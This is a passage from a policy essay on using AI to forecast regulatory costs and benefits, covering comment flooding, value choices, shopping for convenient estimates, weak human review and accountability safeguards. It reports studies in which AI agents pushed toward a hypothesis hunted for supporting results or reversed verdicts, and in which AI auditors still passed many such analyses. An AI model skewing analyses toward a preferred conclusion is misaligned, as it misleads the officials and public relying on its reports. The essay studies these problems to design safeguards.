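Broughel thinks AI could also worsen the information agencies get from public comments. When Congress's audit office surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their rules. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it was some evidence that the sender had a stake in the rule and knew something about it. AI lets anyone produce such comments with little effort. Broughel compares the result to George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which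 buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer a low price for all of them, so the owners of good cars stop selling. An agency that can't tell which comments are informed may discount them all. The factory owner who knows that filters cost $260,000 in old buildings then has little reason to write in.

Comment fraud was a problem before generative AI. According to an investigation by New York's attorney general, which Broughel cites, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fabricated.

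In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly. He calls it an open question whether AI will make government easier to scrutinize.

OSHA's ergonomics rule supports parts of both arguments. OSHA started from an out-of-date injury total even though published statistics had shown the injury rate falling for years. It did not need AI to find the trend, so greater capacity alone might have changed nothing, as Broughel would expect. But a congressional aide with an AI could probably have found the error in an afternoon and asked OSHA to explain it, which is the kind of oversight Caputo has in mind.

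Broughel's argument fits the errors in cost estimates less well. Agencies usually overestimate costs, which makes their rules harder to justify, and better information about baselines and technology would have prevented some of these errors. Incentives outside the agency are one cause of the overestimates, since firms mostly challenge cost estimates that are too low. AI might reduce this imbalance by letting environmental groups and small suppliers check the high estimates, but it could also worsen it if trade associations use AI to send more comments than anyone else.

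Broughel has the stronger argument about what should come first. Cost forecasts for American transit projects improved after the federal government began requiring sponsors to collect data on results and hiring contractors to look for risks in new estimates. Regulatory agencies face no similar pressure, so they could ignore an AI's corrections as easily as they have ignored published statistics.

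### Choices that no forecast can settle

Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether to adopt the solvent rule, because the rule passes a cost-benefit test at a 3% discount rate and fails at 7%. An AI could try to predict part of a discount rate, such as the growth in consumption that accounts for most of the British Treasury's rate. The rest reflects a preference for the present over the future, and data cannot establish how strong a government's preference ought to be.

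The value of a statistical life is also partly a forecast and partly a choice. An AI might estimate what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, but it can't establish whether a government should base its policy on that amount, or whether the government should use a lower figure for people who can afford less. Suppose the solvent rule also has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a death in its first year. At the 7% rate, valuing that life at $10 million adds about $0.93 million to the benefits, and the rule passes. At $3 million, it adds about $0.28 million, and the rule narrowly fails.

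An agency must also decide whose losses count. If 60 of the 300 patients live across a national border and the agency counts only its own residents, annual benefits fall from $7.5 million to $6 million. At the 3% rate, the rule's costs then exceed its benefits by about $3 million. The agency must also decide which effects to include. An AI could predict whether the filters will catch dust as well as solvent, but people disagree about whether the benefits of removing dust should count in favor of a rule on solvent.

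If an agency asks a model for the rule's net benefits, it leaves all these choices to the model. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models justified their budgets in two styles, one focused on sums of money and the other on the content of programs, and the study links the budgets to the norms these justifications imply. An agency would do better to ask a model only for quantities, such as the number of plants or hospital admissions, then choose the values itself and publish the result under the main alternatives, which takes only a spreadsheet.

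### Shopping for a convenient number

An official who wants the solvent rule to look cheap could collect many AI estimates and publish the lowest. Three models and four versions of the prompt would be enough to produce 12 estimates. If these are independent, with an average of $20 million and a standard deviation of $3 million, the lowest will be about $15.1 million on average, even though none of them is biased. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists other choices that researchers can adjust until they get the pattern they want, such as how often they retry a request and how they process the answers, and each new choice multiplies the number of possible results.

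In practice, an agency would have less room than this, because the estimates would not be independent. When Vivalt repeated identical requests to GPT-6 Astra, the forecasts changed by only about 0.01 standard deviations on average, and two alternative prompts made little difference. Switching models may matter more, since the three chatbots Rinehart used gave first-year estimates ranging from 280 to 1,140 hours for the same federal rule.

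Analyses of past data, which agencies use to estimate benefits, leave more room for the analyst's choices to change the result. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 AI analyses of the same immigration data, all of which had passed an AI review. The range containing the middle 95% of the estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's own 95% confidence interval. A reader who sees only one analysis would therefore badly underestimate the uncertainty. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already in a country mostly found that immigration reduced support for the welfare state, while those that used the number arriving were more likely to find the opposite.

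This can happen without anyone telling an AI to cheat. The agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in their first round of analysis. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. An official who keeps asking for another look at an inconvenient estimate might have a similar effect without intending to.

An AI's written conclusion can change even when its estimates barely do. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a prompt that asked for support for a hypothesis hardly changed the estimates but reversed one agent's verdict. The prompt did not sway a second agent, whose share of positive, statistically significant results fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. An agency could therefore publish a misleading summary even if its cost estimate was not skewed, so reviewers should check both.

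### Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human review as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, but also cites evidence that it often works badly. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Judges can also rely on a tool too little. In Kentucky, they adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier habits.

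The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favorably also corrected fewer. This is a bad sign for cost estimates, because the most important errors may be the hardest to check. An economist can look up the price of a filter in minutes but might need days to establish that the AI has missed a cheaper cleaner.

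Some people follow bad advice even when it is easy to check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares US Military Academy cadets with the general public, using questions whose answers people could confirm by looking. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on the system's advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

Reviewers' beliefs about an AI's reliability also affect how carefully they check its work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure. The reviewers appear to have been AI agents, so people might behave differently. When they knew the true error rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Skipping checks saved 21 minutes per draft but added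 an average of 135 minutes of work later, assuming each missed error took 600 minutes to deal with. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the error corrected it.

Several reviewers may not be much better than one. The experts who judged a sample of the analyses by Miao and colleagues agreed only weakly (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). They saw only a summary of each analysis, similar to what a published paper would give.

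Access to the full log probably helps auditors catch AI agents that hunt for results supporting a preferred conclusion. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that could read everything each agent had done, including its code and discarded results. It rejected 57% of the analyses by agents strongly encouraged to hunt for supporting results, compared with 23% of those by agents given neutral instructions. It still passed 43% of the analyses by the agents encouraged to hunt, so a log does not prevent the practice.

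### Before the agency runs a model

Since reviewers miss so much, an agency should settle as much as possible before it sees the AI's answer. Its economists could begin by recording their own estimate for the solvent rule, with a range. Otherwise the AI's number might influence theirs, and nobody could later tell which would have been more accurate. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. The economists could still change their estimate after seeing the AI's, but would have to give a reason.

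For a major rule, this step adds little work because the agency has to make an estimate anyway. But it eliminates most of the time AI could save, and saving time is the main reason officials want to use AI. The agency should also keep the economists' figure out of the prompt so that it doesn't anchor the model.

The agency should then file the exact model version, the prompt and the documents it will give the model, and publish them with the estimate and a log of every run. This is the main defense against shopping, because outsiders could see whether the agency published the run it had planned. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose prompts as routinely as code and data. Fourie and colleagues would match the amount of disclosure to what the model did, so an agency would say little about help with grammar and much more about a cost estimate. However, the agency would have to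 remove firms' confidential data from the published documents, and outsiders could not repeat the run once the developer had retired the model.

The closest precedent is the British government's review of how its own models were checked. In 2012, a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line led to a legal challenge to the Department for Transport's models, as Oldfield and Haig recount in *Analytical modelling and UK government policy*. The government then commissioned Macpherson's *Review of quality assurance*, published in 2013. The review found hundreds of models in use and too much variation in how well organizations checked them, according to the government's progress report a year later.

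Departments began to publish lists of their "business-critical" models, those behind major financial decisions or core functions. The Cabinet Office (2014) published such a list and promised regular updates. *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years* (Government Actuary's Department, 2018) reported that some departments were by then publishing lists regularly, but that their annual reports still gave an incomplete picture. An AI estimate needs much fuller disclosure than these lists provide, since they omit the assumptions a department fed into a model and the number of times it ran the model.

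### Several models, each with a range

The agency should run several models, publish every result, and decide in advance how to combine them, for example by taking the median. This makes it harder to pick a model because it gives the answer the agency wants, and it reduces the effect of one model's mistakes. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on data analysis and found that results could differ even under identical settings. It recommends running each task many times, with models from at least two providers. The Congressional Budget Office's comparison of its economic forecasts with private ones is a loose precedent.

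The computing costs are small. Miao and colleagues spent about $100 on AI runs to judge which of the human researchers' analyses of the immigration data were outliers. When they repeated the exercise with another company's agent, 93% of its classifications matched the originals. A trade association or an environmental group could afford to check an agency's analysis the same way. But agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, because they are trained on much of the same text and may share its errors.

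Each model should also give an 80% range, so that readers can see how uncertain the forecast is. Nobody knows whether models' ranges for regulations would be as reliable as the ones Vivalt tested. A range takes almost no extra work to produce, but officials may resist publishing it because a cost of "$5 million to $40 million" gives opponents of the rule more to attack than "$20 million" does.

British experience suggests that guidance alone may not overcome this resistance. The UK government introduced its guide to sound analysis in 2015 and revised it as *The AQuA Book* (2025). Eight years after the first edition, the National Audit Office (2023) still listed inadequate sensitivity and scenario analysis, which show how results change under different assumptions, among the weaknesses of government models.

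### One official who can say no

A named official should approve the estimate and answer for it. Otherwise, the economists can blame the model for errors, while the people who bought it blame the economists. In Britain, each central government organization has an accounting officer, a senior official responsible for overseeing its models, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022).

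*Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, a draft chapter of the AQuA Book, divides the work further. A commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst carries it out, and an assurer reviews the analyst's checks. One person is accountable overall for each role. For the solvent rule, this would mean that the economist who wrote the prompt could not also approve the result. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* provides a workbook for recording each risk, what the organization is doing about it and who is responsible.

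Naming someone as responsible achieves little if that person has no real control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a manager who is formally responsible for a system but neither understands it nor can change it. The official who signs the solvent estimate should know the model's measured error rate and have the power to reject its number. This takes senior staff time. It may also make the official reluctant to admit later that the estimate was wrong, so someone else should judge the estimate's accuracy.

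### Measuring the result

Before the rule takes effect, the agency should publish a plan for what it will measure, when, and where the data will come from. Otherwise it could wait for the results and choose the most flattering comparison. If the solvent rule costs $20 million as forecast but removes only a third of the expected emissions, the agency could report only that its cost forecast was exact. The plan would commit the agency to reporting the number of plants, the equipment they installed, what they paid and how much emissions fell. It would also list similar unregulated plants for comparison. The agency would start collecting data before the deadline.

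This is probably the most demanding step, because it takes years and firms have to share figures they would rather keep private. The transit agency's before-and-after studies show that it is possible, though a sponsor who wants a federal grant has a stronger reason to cooperate than a factory owner.

Agencies also need to test AI on rules that governments decide after the model's knowledge cutoff, so that the model can't have learned the results in training. The main drawback is delay, which an agency could shorten by scoring early results, such as how many plants bought filters in the first year, while it waits for the total cost. The model would probably be obsolete before the test ended, but its record might still indicate reasonably well how accurate its successors are. On the 21 papers that Vivalt used to test all six models, the five newest had similar mean squared errors, from 0.021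 to 0.024.

Finally, an independent body should check how accurate the estimates are. The White House office that reviews rules is poorly placed to do this because it works for a president who may want a particular rule or repeal to succeed. In Britain, the Government Internal Audit Agency audits the Treasury's business-critical models every year, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Such an audit can find a badly built model, but the independent body would also have to compare forecasts with results.

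The scorekeeper would need a formula that does not reward an agency for publishing uselessly wide ranges. A standard one for 80% ranges is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it,

where lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives $15 million to $25 million for the solvent rule and another gives $5 million to $40 million. If the rule costs $16 million, the narrow range scores 10 and the wide one 35. If it costs $28 million, the narrow range scores 10 + 10 × 3 = 40, and the wide one, still at 35, wins. The scorekeeper could score the economists' recorded range and each model's range in this way, along with a simple correction based on past errors.

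Overconfidence would take fewer rules to detect than a modest difference in accuracy. If a model's 80% ranges really contained only 60% of results, a standard test would need around 40 rules to have a good chance of detecting it. The test would need about 170 rules to distinguish a 40% rate of accurate forecasts from a 30% rate.

The scores would also need consequences to answer Broughel's objection. For example, if an agency's ranges had repeatedly missed the actual outcomes, the White House could require wider ranges in its next analysis, and return the analysis if the agency refused. A president who wanted a rule badly enough could still waive the requirement, but the agency's record would be public.
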